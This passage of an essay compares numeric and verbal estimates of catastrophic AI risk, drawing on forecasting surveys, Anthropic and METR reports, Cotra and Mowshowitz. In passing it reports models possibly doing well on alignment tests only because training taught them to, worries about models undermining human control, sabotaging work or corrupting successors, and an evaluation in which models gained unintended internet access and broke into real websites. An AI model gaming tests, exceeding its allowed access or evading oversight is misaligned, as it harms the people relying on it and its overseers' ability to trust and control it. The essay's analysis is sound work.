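| --- | --- | --- |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | the same | 0.38% |
| Median member of the public, in percent | the same | 2% |
| Median member of the public, as "1 in X" | the same | 1 in 30 million |
| One Anthropic researcher | AI "could kill all humans" | more than 10% |
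| Anthropic, August 2026 | catastrophic harm from misalignment of its current models | "low" |

Anthropic rated the models it had in July 2026, while its researcher spoke about AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet, so the two assessments don't contradict each other.

Suppose a new generation of models appears every six months for ten years, and each brings the same risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe over the decade is then about 0.5% per generation. If "low" means about 0.5%, the researcher and the company agree. If it means 0.01%, the total risk over twenty generations is only 0.2%, and the two can agree only if later models are much more dangerous than today's. Mowshowitz would like future reports to include such projections. The August report covers only present models, including how they might corrupt their successors.

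The probability people give also depends on how the event is defined. The tournament had a question about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%, roughly four and six times their figures for extinction. If a question doesn't define "catastrophe", the answer could therefore be several times higher than one about extinction, even if the respondents agree about AI.

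Format also matters. The public's two answers in the table are much further apart than the experts' or the superforecasters'. "More than 10%" is also ambiguous. It is a bounded report with only a lower limit, so it fits a belief of 11% as well as one of 90%, though many readers will probably remember it as 10%.

An MIT-led Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds, asked them to spread 100 points over five levels of severity. Someone with no particular opinion may start from 20 points for each level, and people tend to stay near the center of whatever scale they see. If such a form accepts only whole points, the lowest nonzero answer is 1%, so an expert who believes the worst level has a 0.01% chance must enter either 0% or 1%. Readers can also misread the points, which may describe how bad a problem will be if it arises. In that case, readers must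 multiply the answer by the chance that the problem arises before comparing it with a forecast of extinction.

A language model's forecast also depends on how the question is worded. A system that cannot report a probability below 5% would give a higher risk of extinction from AI than the median expert did, whatever its underlying estimate.

Readers can't simply average the numbers in the table, or use them to work out what Anthropic means by "low". A fair comparison would require the same people to assess one defined event over one period in both formats.

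### The case for words

The best reason to avoid numbers is that the evidence is weak, so a figure like "0.3%" would look like a measurement when it is a guess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, "to put it generously". There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

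An evaluator can admit all this and still give a range. "Between 0.01% and 1%" shows that the evidence is poor but excludes 10%, which "low" does not clearly do. The ends of the range would be guesses, but so is "low", and readers cannot tell how wide a range "low" covers.

A developer could similarly address the worry about false precision by publishing a key with steps too broad to be mistaken for exact measurements, such as "very low" for anything below 0.1%, "low" for 0.1% to 1% and "moderate" for 1% to 10%. This key would still give the same label to a risk of one in a million and a risk of 0.09%. It would also need to appear beside the word each time, since people understand official phrases less well when the numbers are in a separate table.

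An advantage of words over a bare percentage is that they usually come with reasons. In February, Anthropic explained that it would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior staff with little oversight. Readers can see from this what would change the company's mind. A developer could keep these explanations and add a number to each.

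Numbers can also lose their context when they are repeated. The CBS headline turned a personal estimate into news and left out the period it covers. A company might reasonably fear that its own figure would be treated the same way or used as evidence in a lawsuit. But leaving out numbers doesn't prevent such headlines, since one changed word was enough for the Axios headline about AI risks "rising". Readers who get no number also supply their own, which can be far too high, as in the experiment with climate phrases.

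Another argument for vague wording is that it helps keep companies cooperating. The four companies in METR's pilot took part voluntarily, and each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. METR admits that it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities or safety, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A separate percentage for each company would have ranked them, and a company that expected to come last might have withdrawn. This may well be a good reason for vagueness in a first attempt, but it doesn't explain why METR could not have given one figure for all four companies together. METR itself wants clearer standards for what future assessments disclose.

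### The case for numbers

The most obvious benefit of numbers is that they let readers compare risks. With numbers, readers could have seen how far the risk rose between the February and August reports, and whether METR and Anthropic meant the same thing by "low". But numbers are comparable only if they use the same definition of the event and the period. If February's figure had included innocent mistakes and August's had not, a change from 0.05% to 0.2% would have looked more informative than it was. Words need a fixed definition just as much, though readers can more easily overlook that it is missing.

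Supporters of numbers also hope that they would hold developers to their commitments. Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is clearly dangerous but technically falls short. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even in cases that "should not count", because otherwise the commitments mean little. A company can stretch the meaning of "low" without telling anyone, but it would have to raise its accepted risk from 0.1% to 0.5% in public. But when a number decides whether a model may be released, the people who estimate that number also have a reason to bias it.

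The third argument is that people can check numbers later. Cotra complains that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Stating probabilities wouldn't help much with catastrophes themselves, because if a developer states a risk of 0.1% and no catastrophe occurs, that outcome would be almost as likely if the true risk were 5%.

Evaluators can check smaller claims much sooner. Mowshowitz mentions an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, or about once in 47,000 runs. Anthropic found this only in a later review. The rate is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, but a developer could have forecast how often its test environments would fail, or how likely its monitoring was to detect the failures.

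In the August report, Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict, and filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons were found to have been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as The Next Web reported. Readers could tell that the earlier assessment was too favorable without waiting for an attack, because one of its assumptions was false. If Anthropic had given a probability for each such assumption in February, such as a 95% chance that the filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to, outsiders could now begin to grade its estimates. Out of twenty independent assumptions stated at 95%, about one should fail. If five failed, the developer would almost certainly have been overconfident, and readers could give less weight to its next claim that a risk is "very low".
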